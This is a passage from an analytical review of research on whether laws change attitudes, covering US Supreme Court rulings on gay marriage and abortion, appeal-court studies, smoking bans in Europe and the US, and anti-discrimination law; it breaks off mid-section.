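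The ruling may even have changed attitudes in a country where it had no legal force. In *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) compared Israelis interviewed for the European Social Survey before and after the American decision. Those interviewed afterwards were more hostile to homosexuality. Turnbull-Dugarte calls this an anticipatory backlash against rights that Israel might grant next. The comparison assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, but they may not have been, because interviewers tend to reach busy people last.

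### The abortion ruling of 2022

The 2015 ruling matched majority opinion, so Tankard and Paluck could not tell whether people had responded to the Court or to the public's reaction. Researchers gained a ruling that conflicted with majority opinion in June 2022, when the Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The decision upheld a Mississippi law banning most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy and overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. About two-thirds of Americans support legal abortion in many or all circumstances, according to *Abortion Attitudes and Polarization in the American Electorate* (Cassese, Ondercin and Randall, 2025).

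For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed 2,133 people about the Court in April 2022. The timing was lucky, because on 2 May the website Politico published a leaked draft of the decision, which surprised even members of the Court. The researchers surveyed the same people again in mid-May and three days after the final ruling of 24 June. Each time they also surveyed about 5,000 new people.

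The two samples have different weaknesses, so a result is more believable if it appears in both. About a quarter of the original group had dropped out by June, and those who stayed may have worked out what the researchers wanted to know. The new respondents had neither problem, but differences between one group of them and the next could be mistaken for changes of opinion.

| Change, in percentage points | Same people again | New people each time |
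|---|---|---|
| Perceived public support for legal abortion, after the ruling | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Own support for legal abortion, after the ruling | No clear change | +2.6 |
| Own moral opposition to abortion, after the ruling | No clear change | No clear change |
| Belief that the Court should overturn *Roe*, after the leak | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| Court's legitimacy among Democrats, April to June | −11.3 | −11.4 |
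| Court's legitimacy among Republicans, April to June | +7.8 | +7.1 |

People came to think that public support for legal abortion was higher, although the Court had just ruled the other way. They did not become more or less likely to think abortion wrong. The leak did increase the belief that the Court should overturn *Roe*, mainly among Republicans. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that people will follow the Court on constitutional questions while keeping their own view of abortion. Party loyalty could equally explain the increase, since overturning *Roe* had been a Republican goal for decades.

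One other belief moved towards the law. The researchers asked at what week a fetus is "viable, that is, a human life", and the average answer fell from just above 15 weeks to just below, by about a week in one sample and two-thirds of a week in the other. Clark and colleagues think the Mississippi limit had fixed the number 15 in people's minds. This is the closest the study came to finding a moral change, because someone who thinks human life begins earlier has a reason to object to abortion earlier. But the question treats being viable and being a human life as the same thing, while doctors use "viable" to mean able to survive outside the womb, which happens much later than 15 weeks. Respondents' moral opposition to abortion also did not rise.

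### The Court or the crowd?

Clark and colleagues suggest that people revise their view of public opinion based on how journalists and the public respond to a Court decision. If people had instead treated this ruling itself as news about majority opinion, they should have lowered their estimates of support for legal abortion.

The researchers found 21 polls on abortion from around the time of the ruling. Twenty showed strong support for abortion rights, and news organisations reported only those 20. Immediately after the ruling, about 4 million tweets engaged with polls showing majority support. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 tweets that mentioned such polls and found that the writers were preoccupied with the gap between the Court and the public.

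This account also fits the 2015 result, because the Court's ruling and the public reaction then favored the same side. But the evidence that social media was responsible is only circumstantial. People who had learned of the leak from social media estimated public support for legal abortion 3 points higher than other people did. They were also 11 points more supportive of it themselves, so they may already have differed from other people before the leak. Fewer than a quarter of Americans used Twitter, and the rest could have drawn the same conclusion from protests, television or conversations.

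The timing of the questions is a bigger weakness. Clark and colleagues first asked about perceived norms in mid-May, nearly two weeks after the draft leaked, so they may have missed the largest part of the change. They also have no earlier trend to project forward, as an interrupted time series normally requires. Ordinary drift is unlikely to explain the change they measured, though. Americans' own support for legal abortion had grown by about 6 points in a decade, or less than a tenth of a point in the six weeks between the surveys.

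The largest changes were in opinions of the Court itself. Clark and colleagues measured its legitimacy with five questions, such as whether people could usually trust it to make decisions that are right for the country. Political scientists had long believed that unpopular rulings do little damage to the Court's legitimacy. The June figures may partly reflect other decisions, since the Court also ruled on guns and on church and state that month. But its standing among Democrats had already fallen by 6.5 to 7.9 points after the leak, and it had made no other widely noticed decision between the April survey and the leak. If Bilz and Nadler are right that persuasion depends on trust in the lawmaker, *Dobbs* made the Court less persuasive to the people who most disagreed with the ruling.

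### The older evidence from *Roe v. Wade*

Average opinion can stay the same while groups move further apart. *Republican Schoolmaster* (Franklin and Kosaki, 1989), named after the idea that the Court teaches citizens what is right, provides the classic evidence. It found that after *Roe*, Americans became more supportive of abortion to protect a woman's health, as the schoolmaster theory would predict. But they became more divided on "discretionary" abortions, such as when a woman is unmarried or wants no more children. Groups that had leaned against these abortions became more opposed, while those that had leaned in favour became more supportive.

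Franklin and Kosaki attributed the split to differences in whom people talked to. A Catholic who heard about *Roe* in 1973 probably discussed it mostly with other Catholics and came away with more reasons to oppose it. Somebody whose friends approved of the decision would have heard reasons to support it. Nearly all groups already leaned the same way on abortion for health reasons, so conversation pushed them all further that way. In Clark and colleagues' account, too, the reaction to a ruling matters more than the ruling itself, but people in 2022 seem to have learned something about the whole country, while Franklin and Kosaki's citizens listened to their own circle.

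The evidence is weaker than the theory. Researchers in this period often had to rely on surveys taken months after a ruling, or to compare people who had heard of it with people who had not. People who follow the news are more likely to have heard of a ruling and usually have firmer opinions, so the two groups' views might have diverged even without it.

Historians have also questioned how much of the later conflict over abortion *Roe* caused. Greenhouse and Siegel point out in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* that the Catholic Church was already campaigning against abortion before the decision, and that Republican strategists were using the issue to attract traditionally Democratic voters in the 1972 presidential campaign. The legal scholar Cary Franklin agrees in *Roe as We Know It* that newer historical work substantially undermines the usual story, in which the Court provoked a backlash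 by cutting short a peaceful trend towards liberal state laws. *Roe* may still have affected opinion. But if activists and politicians were already polarizing the public, polls that show a wider gap after 1973 don't measure how much the ruling added.

### Judges chosen by chance

A better comparison would be between places where a court ruled one way and similar places where a court ruled the other way. The economist Daniel Chen and his co-authors have looked for such a comparison in the US Courts of Appeals, which sit between the trial courts and the Supreme Court. Twelve of these courts each cover a region called a circuit, in most cases made up of several states. Each ruling sets a precedent for the whole circuit, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 2 per cent of these rulings. Three judges hear each case, and the courts assign them more or less at random.

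In *Can policies affect preferences?*, Chen, Levonyan and Yeh (2025) collected 145 abortion rulings from 1971 to 2004, most of them on restrictions such as waiting periods or a duty to notify a minor's parents. The researchers estimate that replacing three judges appointed by Republican presidents with three appointed by Democrats raises the chance of a ruling for abortion rights by about 29 percentage points. Because a circuit is assigned judges by chance, its rulings also depend partly on chance.

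To see how they estimate the effect of rulings on attitudes, suppose opposition to abortion is 2 points higher in circuits that drew three Democratic appointees than in circuits that drew three Republican ones. If the judges influence the public only through their rulings, then 29 extra rulings per hundred cases produced those 2 points, so one ruling must raise opposition by 2 ÷ 0.29, or about 7 points. The method is valid, but it magnifies chance differences as well as real effects, so a 2-point difference that arose by chance would also appear as a 7-point effect.

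Chen and colleagues measured attitudes with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans for decades whether abortion should be legal in various circumstances. They estimated the effect of rulings in four ways. One compares rulings without using the random assignment, and the other three use different facts about the judges to predict how they would rule. The table shows the effect of a ruling for abortion rights, compared with a ruling against them, on how often people said abortion should be illegal.

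| Method | Republicans, same year | Republicans, two years later | Democrats, same year | Democrats, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of rulings | +4.8 | −0.6 | +4.0 | +1.6 |
| Judges' party, religion and race | +21.6 | −15.4 | +5.8 | −3.9 |
| All recorded facts about the judges | +5.6 | −0.6 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Facts picked by an algorithm | +8.9 | −0.8 | +2.3 | −6.2 |

The researchers conclude that rulings for abortion rights provoke a backlash, and that people then move towards the ruling within two years. The table supports the backlash better than the later shift. All four methods show a statistically significant increase in Republicans' opposition to abortion. Two years later the backlash had gone, but only one method shows that Republicans had become significantly more favourable to abortion than they would have been after the opposite ruling, and only one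 other method shows the same for Democrats. When the researchers added years without any ruling to the comparison, two methods showed this effect for Republicans and none did for Democrats at the usual level of significance.

The size of the backlash is also difficult to believe. Chen and colleagues show that local newspapers mentioned abortion rulings more often when there were more of them, but many people would still never have heard of an appeal court's decision on parental notification. Yet the estimates imply that such a decision turned 5 to 22 percent of Republicans against abortion in a typical circumstance. *Dobbs* was front-page news for weeks, but Clark and colleagues found that personal support for legal abortion changed by at most 2.6 points.

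Chen and colleagues argue that the backlash faded because opponents eventually found that protesting, donating and organising were no longer worth the effort. That may explain the protests, but it can't explain why people's survey answers changed, because telling a pollster that abortion should be illegal takes no effort. A more promising explanation is that the rulings altered ordinary life. Within two years of a ruling for abortion rights, states in the circuit were about 18 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than after the opposite ruling. Some residents may have got used to the new rules, much as Allport would have predicted. However, the survey asked what the law should allow, so it measured policy support rather than moral judgement.

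### Obscenity and moral judgement

In *How do rights revolutions occur?*, Chen and Yeh applied the same method to a plainly moral question. They studied how 175 appeal court rulings on obscenity between 1958 and 2008 affected the share of Americans who said that certain kinds of sex were "not wrong at all". In their preferred estimate, a ruling in favour of free expression raised that share by an average of 1.4 percentage points for premarital sex, 0.8 for extramarital sex and 0.3 for gay sex over the next four years.

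Effects this small are plausible, but their direction differs between versions of the estimate. For premarital sex, one version gives a fall of 5.7 points and another a rise of 4.7. Some of the paper's other results suggest that the method does not measure the size of effects reliably. Chen and Yeh estimate that a permissive ruling reduced arrests for offences against families and children by 56 per 100,000 people, although the average was only 46. They also find that men reported about 11 more female partners in total but only 0.28 more a year, a gap that would take roughly 40 years to add up to 11. They acknowledge that some men may have exaggerated.

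They also argue that conservative rulings backfired in the earlier part of their data, when the conduct was rarer, and that liberal rulings made attitudes more liberal in the later part. They base this on Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which people can take a crackdown as a sign that the forbidden conduct is widespread. This makes the conduct look more normal if it had seemed rare, but adds to the honour of abstaining if it was already common. But the two periods they compare, 1973 to 1993 and 1980 to 2000, overlap by 13 years, so the data can't cleanly separate a period of backlash from a later one in which rulings persuaded people.

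### Copying out the news

To test whether news of a ruling could change attitudes by itself, Chen and Yeh hired people online to type out paragraphs for 10 cents each. Their paper, *Shaping Societal Norms*, reproduces the texts. Everyone began with three filler paragraphs in a language most of them could not read. The fourth paragraph varied. Some workers typed a short report of a liberal ruling, such as one in which a judge allowed a gay pornography website to keep filming in a house in Miami. Others typed a short report of a conservative ruling, such as one in which a court let a Florida county require dancers in bikini bars to stay six feet from customers. A control group typed a passage about jazz. The workers then answered questions from the General Social Survey for another 50 cents.

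The design was clever because it gave the workers a reason to read every word without making it obvious that anyone might be trying to persuade them. They also had no time to buy a magazine or break a law, so the threat of punishment can't account for the results.

The working paper version, by Chen and Yeh (2022), covers the first two rounds. In the first, with 197 workers mostly from India and the United States, acceptance of gay sex rose by 6.4 points with each step from a conservative report to the jazz passage, and from the jazz passage to a liberal report. In the second, with 548 Americans, the figure was 3.5 points. Chen and Yeh call these effects very strong in the working paper, while the 2025 article calls the experiment's results "marginally significant", which is fairer because neither figure meets the usual standard of statistical significance. The same question stood out in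 both rounds, which is somewhat reassuring. Attitudes to premarital, extramarital or teenage sex did not clearly change, and support for sex education fell in the first round and rose in the second.

The workers' beliefs about other people changed more clearly. As the model predicts, a conservative report in the second round added 2.5 points to their estimate of how many people have had extramarital sex.

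A third round, with 600 Americans, brought the total to 1,345. Religious workers who typed out liberal rulings became more conservative and identified more strongly as Republicans. They also thought that other people's standards were more liberal, so they had noticed the message and moved away from it. In an early draft of the judge study, *Do Policies Affect Preferences?*, Chen, Levonyan and Yeh had workers copy out reports of abortion rulings. The reports of liberal rulings made the workers' opinions more conservative.

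### What a few weeks can miss

Tankard and Paluck followed people for about five months, and Clark and colleagues' study ended three days after the final ruling. Such short periods leave little time for other events to affect the results, and they are long enough to detect changes in perceived norms, which can shift as soon as people see the news. Personal attitudes may take longer to change, especially if they depend on what people do under the new law. For example, a gay couple's happy marriage could not have changed their neighbours' minds in Alabama within a week of the ruling that allowed it.

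If support for gay marriage was growing by 2 points a year and the 2015 ruling doubled that rate, the ruling would have added a third of a point after two months. A panel of 1,063 people would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points even if only one person in twenty changed their answer between interviews, for any reason, so the researchers would report no change. After three years, the ruling would have added 6 points, a very large effect for this field.

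A change in perceived norms could slowly change attitudes, for instance by making gay people feel safe enough to come out at work. That effect would hardly show up in the first month. It also might never happen, and we can't tell from Tankard and Paluck's data whether it does.

Short study periods can also make effects look too large. People who have just typed out a news story may forget it within days, and anger after an unpopular decision may pass. Chen and colleagues cite Ura's study of several decades of Supreme Court decisions, which found a quick backlash that soon faded, so polling that stopped after a month would have recorded only the backlash.

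Waiting longer to measure opinion brings back the problems described in Section 3. In *Differential Effects of the US Supreme Court's Same-Sex Marriage Decision*, Perrin, Smith and colleagues (2017) surveyed Americans before the marriage ruling, after it and again a year later. They used a new sample each time and surveyed only 407 people in total. If the three samples were equal in size, the margin of error on a change in support between surveys would be about 12 percentage points. A larger sample would fix this, but a study that ran until 2018 would also have picked up any effects of the bitter 2016 presidential election.

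## Did smoking bans change attitudes?

On 29 March 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, including pubs and restaurants, without allowing separate smoking rooms. Most people never hear about an appeal court's ruling, but anyone who went to an Irish pub could see that the law had changed. A ban like this also changes what people do every week, so it tests Allport's claim that feelings follow conduct better than a court case does. Support for indoor bans rose sharply once they were in force, but it is much harder to tell whether people also came to think that smoking near others is wrong.

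### Ireland and the United Kingdom

In *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues interviewed 769 Irish smokers by telephone shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it. They did the same with 416 smokers in the UK, where smoking in pubs was still legal. Before the ban, 98 per cent of smokers in both countries had seen people smoking on their last visit to a pub. At the second interview, the figure was 5 per cent in Ireland and 97 per cent in the UK.

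The interviewers asked whether smoking should be allowed in all, some or none of the indoor areas of various places. The share of Irish smokers who answered "none" rose for every place.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs | 13% | 46% |

Support for smoking bans rose more in Ireland than in the UK for all seven kinds of place studied, after the researchers adjusted for age, income and how heavily people smoked. A shared trend can't fully explain the change for pubs. At the second interview, only 25 per cent of UK smokers supported a total ban in pubs when asked directly, compared with 64 per cent in Ireland. Even if no UK smokers had supported such a ban a year earlier, UK support would have risen by only 25 points. Irish support rose by 33 points on a different question that fewer people answered in favour of a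 ban. The ban therefore probably added at least 8 points, and almost certainly a good deal more.

These answers measure support for a policy, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. After the ban, 46 per cent of Irish smokers said pubs should allow no smoking indoors, 64 per cent supported "the total ban" in pubs, and 83 per cent called the bans in pubs and other places a good thing. Many evidently approved of the law overall but would still have liked a smoking room.

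Smoking at home and in cars is a better guide to moral change, because the law did not restrict it in either place. Bilz and Nadler suggested looking for this kind of restraint where a ban does not apply. The share of smokers who allowed smoking at home fell by similar amounts in Ireland, from 85 to 80 per cent, and in the UK, from 82 to 76 per cent. The share who smoked as usual in a car with non-smokers fell from 38 to 30 per cent in the UK, but went from 42 to 45 per cent in Ireland, a change that was not statistically significant. If the ban had convinced Irish smokers that it was wrong to make others breathe smoke, fewer of them should have smoked as usual with non-smokers in the car. These figures show no sign of such an effect, although samples of this size could miss one of a few points.

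### Six years in France

France banned smoking in workplaces in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* (Fong, Craig and colleagues, 2013) reports surveys of smokers and non-smokers taken just before the first ban and again in late 2008 and late 2012.

| Support for a total ban | Before | Late 2008 | Late 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
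| Restaurants, smokers | 52.8% | 77.4% | 87.9% |
| Restaurants, non-smokers | 79.5% | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| Bars, smokers | 29.1% | 61.0% | 77.3% |
| Bars, non-smokers | 62.4% | 82.2% | 87.5% |

The gains lasted and kept growing, which the Irish study was too short to show. But this longer study had no comparison country, and the government ran media campaigns about second-hand smoke before each ban. The researchers also included people who had quit in their group of smokers. By 2012 these former smokers made up about 17 per cent of the group, and a ban no longer restricted them.

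The share of French smokers with smoke-free homes rose from 23 to 37 per cent over the same period, or 14 points in nearly six years. The UK figures above imply a rise of 6 points in one year without a ban, so the French law may not have contributed to the rise in France.

*Comprehensive smoke-free policies attract more support from smokers in Europe* supplies part of the missing comparison. It followed 4,945 smokers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, and used the UK, which had not yet introduced its ban, to measure the underlying trend. Smokers' support rose more after comprehensive laws than after partial ones. If support had depended only on how little a law inconvenienced smokers, it should have risen more after the partial laws.

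Support grew more slowly among England's smokers. *Smokefree the first ten years* (2017), a report by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), puts their support for the English law at 40 per cent when it began in 2007 and 55 per cent ten years later. These figures describe rather different groups of people, because many of the smokers of 2007 had quit or died by 2017 and others had started, though ASH takes the increase as a clear sign of success.

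### Dislike of smokers

The strongest evidence that bans changed personal attitudes comes from the United States, where states banned smoking in restaurants at different times. Pacheco (2013) used these differences in timing in *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*. After a ban, people disliked smokers more and thought second-hand smoke more harmful. Those who had lived under a ban for a long time were also more supportive of further restrictions in public places.

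According to the University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* (2012), Pacheco's earlier research found that people were more likely to support a ban the closer they lived to a state that already had one, and that their own politicians eventually responded by passing one. Opinion in many states was therefore probably changing before the ban passed, which could make the ban's effect on attitudes look larger than it was. The spillover could also make the effect look smaller, because people in the comparison states were partly responding to their neighbours' bans. The 2013 study also predates the newer methods for studying laws that take effect at different times.

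Even if bans did cause the antipathy, people can dislike smokers without thinking that smoking is wrong. A restaurant ban sends smokers out to the pavement, where people who never sat near the smoking section have to walk past them. The smoke in the doorway may have annoyed some of those people without changing their moral views. Some smokers clearly felt unwelcome. According to Gallup, the share of smokers who felt that smoking restrictions unjustly discriminated against them fell from 39 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2001, and then began to climb.

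The change in beliefs about harm fits the mechanism in Section 2, in which people learn from a law that something is more dangerous than they had thought. The change could also give smokers a moral reason to support a ban. In *What is behind smoker support for new smokefree areas?*, Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,376 smokers in New Zealand and found that those who knew more about the dangers of second-hand smoke were more likely to strongly support new smoke-free areas. But they interviewed each smoker only once, and people who already favour restrictions may be more willing to believe that smoke is harmful.

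### Parks, campuses and prisons

Living under a smoking ban does not seem to reliably win people over in outdoor and semi-private places, such as parks, university campuses and blocks of flats. Boderie, Sheikh and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places*. They identified 12 studies of support before and after a ban. Six found a significant increase and six found no significant change. One of the six increases was measured between six months and three years after a hospital ban began, so it doesn't include any change when the ban started.

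Only one of the 12 studies had a control group. It compared a university campus that introduced a ban with one that did not. Support was measured on a scale from 1 to 5, with lower scores meaning more support. The average went from 2.52 to 1.71 on the campus with the ban and from 2.59 to 2.63 on the other. The difference is large, but because the study compared only two campuses, anything else that happened at either one could have contributed to it.

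Boderie and colleagues suggest that support often failed to rise because it was already high. This is plausible for the non-smokers at one university, 92 per cent of whom supported a ban before it started. But it can't explain a study of public parks, where support was 46 per cent just before the ban and 47 per cent after it. It also can't explain the results from Scottish prisons, where prisoners' support went from 25 to 27 per cent, although they lived with the ban all day. Some of the other studies may have been too small to detect a real gain. On one campus, smokers' support rose from 66 to 73 per cent, which the review counts as no significant change.

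Outdoor smoke is also less dangerous to others, so a ban in a park gives people less reason to think smoking there is wrong. They may be less pleased with the ban too, because the absence of smoke is harder to notice in a large park than in a pub.

### What smokers think others think

Scotland's ban began in March 2006, more than a year before England's. In *A longitudinal study of policy effect (smoke-free legislation) on smoking norms*, Brown, Moodie and Hastings used the gap to compare 507 smokers in Scotland with 507 in the rest of the UK, just before the Scottish ban and a year later. Support for a ban rose in both groups, but significantly more in Scotland. Both groups also came to see smoking as less socially acceptable. This change was somewhat greater in Scotland, but the two groups did not differ significantly at the second interview.

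That is a weak result for a law that was supposed to change norms, because the measure was biased towards finding a change. One of its three questions asked whether there were fewer and fewer places where the person felt comfortable smoking, and a ban in every pub could raise agreement with that even if disapproval of smoking had not increased. However, the rest of the UK was a poor control group by the second interview, because its own bans were only months away and people there had probably heard the same arguments. Only about half of each sample took part in the second survey, which also makes a modest difference harder to detect.

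*Scotland smoke free spaces 20 evidence briefing*, a review written two decades after the ban, credits the law with having "altered social norms". This is true in the sense that people stopped smoking in Scottish pubs, but surveys over a longer period suggest that smokers did not, in the end, feel more disapproval from others.

*Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* (East, Hitchman and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,831 daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. All four countries had increasingly restricted smoking, so the researchers predicted that smokers would report growing disapproval. The share who agreed that society disapproved of smoking rose from 83 per cent in 2002 to 87 per cent in 2006–07, then fell to 78 per cent by 2013–15. The share who said that people important to them thought they should not smoke fell from 89 to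 82 per cent over the whole period. Smokers' own opinions of smoking fluctuated but changed little overall, with 54 per cent negative in 2002 and 55 per cent at the end.

The bans themselves may be part of the explanation. By 2007 they covered the UK, Australia and much of North America. A smoker who always goes outside gives other people little reason to complain, so he may conclude that they mind less than they used to. East and colleagues suggest this but say it would be difficult to test.

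The smokers who felt the most disapproval may also have been the most likely to quit, and these surveys left out anyone who had quit. Suppose that 89 out of 100 smokers have families who want them to quit. If 40 of those 89 quit and none of the other 11 do, then 49 of the remaining 60 smokers, or 82 per cent, have families who want them to quit. This matches the observed fall without any family changing its mind. But it requires everyone who quits to have a family who wanted them to, so selective quitting can hardly explain the whole fall.

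These surveys covered daily smokers, and attitudes may have changed more among everyone else. East and colleagues cite a study of young people in Britain which found that the share who thought smoking was "OK" fell between 1998 and 2015. Neither trend shows the effect of a ban alone, because governments also raised tobacco taxes, restricted advertising and put stronger warnings on packets during those years.

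### Fears that did not come true

A smoker who comes to support a ban may have decided that smoking near others is wrong, or he may have found the ban less bad than he expected. Before a ban, people can only guess what it will be like, and publicans and newspapers may predict ruin. If the pubs stay open and the evenings are still pleasant, a smoker may come to support the law for that reason alone, as Martin did.

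Bar workers are useful for testing this idea because they had the most to lose. In *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*, Hilton, Semple and colleagues (2007) interviewed 266 of them in Scotland before and after the ban. Pursell, Allwright and colleagues (2007) had asked 220 bar workers in Ireland nearly identical questions for *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions*.

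| Share who agreed | Scotland, before | Scotland, after | Ireland, before | Ireland, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I agree with the ban | 67.7% | 78.3% | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| It will hurt (has hurt) business | 50.5% | 19.2% | 50.9% | 62.7% |
| Fewer people will visit (now visit) bars | 42.0% | 14.7% | 41.8% | 62.7% |
| It is needed to protect workers' health | 77.7% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 91.8% |

The Scottish results look like a clear case of fears that did not come true. Worries about business fell by more than half, support for the ban rose, and beliefs about health hardly changed. Support also rose more in the age group whose worries fell more. Among workers over 30, the share who thought the ban was bad for business fell by 48 points and support rose by 17, compared with 24 and 8 points among younger workers.

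In Ireland, support rose even more, although the workers believed their fears about trade had come true. The share who both agreed with the ban and thought it bad for business rose from 24 to 42 per cent, so support can rise without relief about trade. Most of the Irish workers were volunteers rather than a random sample, and those who dropped out were more likely to smoke, but neither fact explains why the people who stayed became both more pessimistic about business and more supportive of the ban.

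The timing of the interviews may explain some of the difference between the two countries. Hilton and colleagues did their follow-up interviews between May and July, two to four months after the ban, when smokers could comfortably stand outside. Pursell and colleagues waited a year. The Scottish workers may have stopped worrying too soon, and the twenty-year briefing mentions one study that found an immediate negative economic effect in Scotland.

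The share of Irish workers who thought smoke-free bars were more comfortable to visit rose from 78 to 91 per cent. Agreement with this was far more closely associated with support for the ban than views about business were. Many workers seem to have found smoke-free pubs nicer than they expected, and to have thought this worth some lost business.

### Getting used to it

Habituation is another possible explanation. People may stop objecting to a rule just because they have got used to it, even if it turned out no better than they feared. They would then go outside to smoke out of habit, much as they put on a seatbelt, without having thought further about the reasons for the rule.

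Habituation should take time, and the French figures suggest that it played some part. About 70 per cent of the rise in smokers' support for smoke-free restaurants had happened by late 2008, less than a year after that ban began. Such a quick change looks more like a response to the first few smoke-free meals, or to the campaigns beforehand, than habituation. The slower rise over the next four years could reflect habituation or a general trend against smoking. Pacheco's finding about long exposure to bans is similarly ambiguous.

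The outdoor studies are evidence against the idea that habituation is a general rule. If people came to accept any restriction they lived with, support should have risen in the parks and prisons too. Supporters of the theory could reply that most of those studies ended too early, but support among Irish smokers rose in less than nine months.

### Was there a moral change?

The study of Irish bar workers provides some evidence that attitudes changed. The share who thought the ban was needed to protect workers' health rose by 10 points, and their own health was at stake. But the study had no control group, and Scottish bar workers, who answered the same question, showed no significant change. In both countries, about four in five workers already held this belief before the law, so it can't have been new to most of them.

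Pub customers did not talk much about health either. *Public health or social impacts* reports interviews with 67 customers of eight Scottish bars before the ban and 62 after it. The government had presented the law mainly as a health measure, but both supporters and opponents tended to talk about personal freedom and practical matters. People don't always give their real reasons in interviews, but if the ban had changed many customers' moral views, there should have been some sign of it in their arguments.

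The most likely explanation for the quick rise in support therefore seems to be that people's fears about the bans did not come true and they were pleasantly surprised by the results. Support may have grown further as people got used to the bans. Pacheco's results are consistent with a real change in how Americans saw smokers and secondhand smoke, but in Ireland, where support rose fastest, smokers did not become more considerate in their own cars.

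Some people accepted the moral case for the law but did not support it. Among the Irish bar workers who were undecided about the ban or against it a year after the first survey, 71 per cent agreed that it was needed to protect workers' health.

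## Have anti-discrimination laws reduced prejudice?

Anti-discrimination laws can reduce unequal treatment without reducing prejudice, because an employer who obeys them may still dislike the people he hires. Researchers know more about the laws' effect on treatment than about their effect on prejudice. But for laws protecting gay workers, Hebl, Barron and colleagues (2016), in *The efficacy of sexual orientation anti-discrimination legislation*, call even the research on treatment limited.

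### Unequal treatment

According to Barron and Hebl's *The Force of Law* (2013), scholars largely accept that American law reduced discrimination against black workers and women. Irvine's *The Mental Health Effects of State and Local Sexual Orientation Anti-Discrimination Laws* cites recent studies in which people in same-sex couples did better in the labour market after their state or city banned discrimination based on sexual orientation.

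Fear of lawsuits may explain much of the improvement in how employers treat workers, even though the risk is tiny. Barron and Hebl cite an estimate that, where the law protects gay and lesbian employees, between 1 and 8 in every 10,000 of them file a complaint each year. At that rate, a firm with 100 gay employees could expect one complaint every 12 to 100 years. But a single lawsuit can be expensive, and employers may overestimate the risk.

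Behaviour can also change when a court sides with someone who discriminates. In *Reducing Prejudice Through Law*, Burke and Sommers (2022) describe a study by Barak-Corren, which found that American wedding businesses became less willing to serve same-sex couples after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 for a baker who had refused to make a gay couple's wedding cake. Some owners may have come to think worse of gay couples, but others had probably objected all along and now felt free to refuse.

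### White attitudes and the Civil Rights Act

When the Supreme Court upheld segregation in 1896, it called legislation "powerless to eradicate racial instincts". The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the obvious test of that claim because, by the time it passed, pollsters had been asking white Americans about segregation for two decades.

The sociologists Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported many of these polls in *Scientific American* in 1956 and 1964. About 30 per cent of white Americans said in 1942 that white and black students should go to the same schools rather than separate ones. About half said so in 1956, and more than 60 per cent did in 1963. Among white Southerners the figure rose from 2 per cent to about 15 and then to about 30. Much of the change therefore came before the Act, though some of it followed the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation.

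White Southerners' attitudes seem to have changed faster after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 than before it. Gallup asked white parents in the South whether they would object to sending their children to a school with a few black pupils. About 72 per cent said they would in 1959, 61 per cent in 1963 and 16 per cent in 1970. Had objections kept falling at the 1959–63 rate, a little over 40 per cent would still have objected in 1970.

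But two early polls are weak evidence of a trend, and Hyman and Sheatsley's figures suggest that Southern opinion was already changing faster before the Act. Support for shared schools there grew by about 1 point a year between 1942 and 1956 and about 2 points a year between 1956 and 1963. The Act also came during a mass protest movement, which Americans watched on television and which helped get the Act passed.

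Even if the Act sped up the change, its message may not have been the reason. The Act allowed the federal government to withhold money from segregated school districts, and by the early 1970s most black children in the South went to school with at least some white children. Parents may have stopped objecting because they had seen mixed classrooms. Burke and Sommers describe an older study of public housing by Deutsch and Collins, which found that white families placed in integrated buildings expressed less racist attitudes towards their black neighbours than families placed in segregated ones. Some parents may also have seen no point in telling a pollster that they objected to something that had already happened.

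### Agreeing with the principle

White Americans were much less keen on measures to put integration into practice than on the principle. When courts first ordered school districts to bus children between neighbourhoods, 83 per cent of white Americans opposed it, according to Bilz and Nadler. By then, at least three-quarters told pollsters that black and white children should go to the same schools. Together, these figures imply that at least 58 per cent held both views.

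A parent can sincerely believe in integration and still not want a six-year-old to spend an hour on a bus. But few families acted on the principle in other ways, such as choosing a mixed neighbourhood. Bilz and Nadler discuss the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg's argument that the campaign against segregation ended the official practice without achieving integration. Half a century after the 1954 ruling, they write, schools and city neighbourhoods were if anything more segregated than ever. This suggests that polls on the principle of integration exaggerated how much white Americans had changed, though it doesn't show that prejudice stayed the same, because income and house prices also affect where people live.

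Support for enforcement can depend on what the law is. Burke and Sommers describe an experiment by Sniderman and Piazza, who asked Americans about reserving some federal contracts for minorities. Most people supported the idea if they had heard that it was already law, and most opposed it if they had not. Sniderman and Piazza suggest that people either thought their views ought to match the law or assumed that an enacted policy must have some merit. In either case, people could have supported the policy without thinking any better of the minorities concerned.

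### Job applicants in Texas

Barron and Hebl studied behaviour that anti-discrimination law hardly regulates. For example, nobody can realistically sue a shop manager for failing to smile at an applicant. Bilz and Nadler use this kind of behaviour to distinguish moral change from simple obedience.

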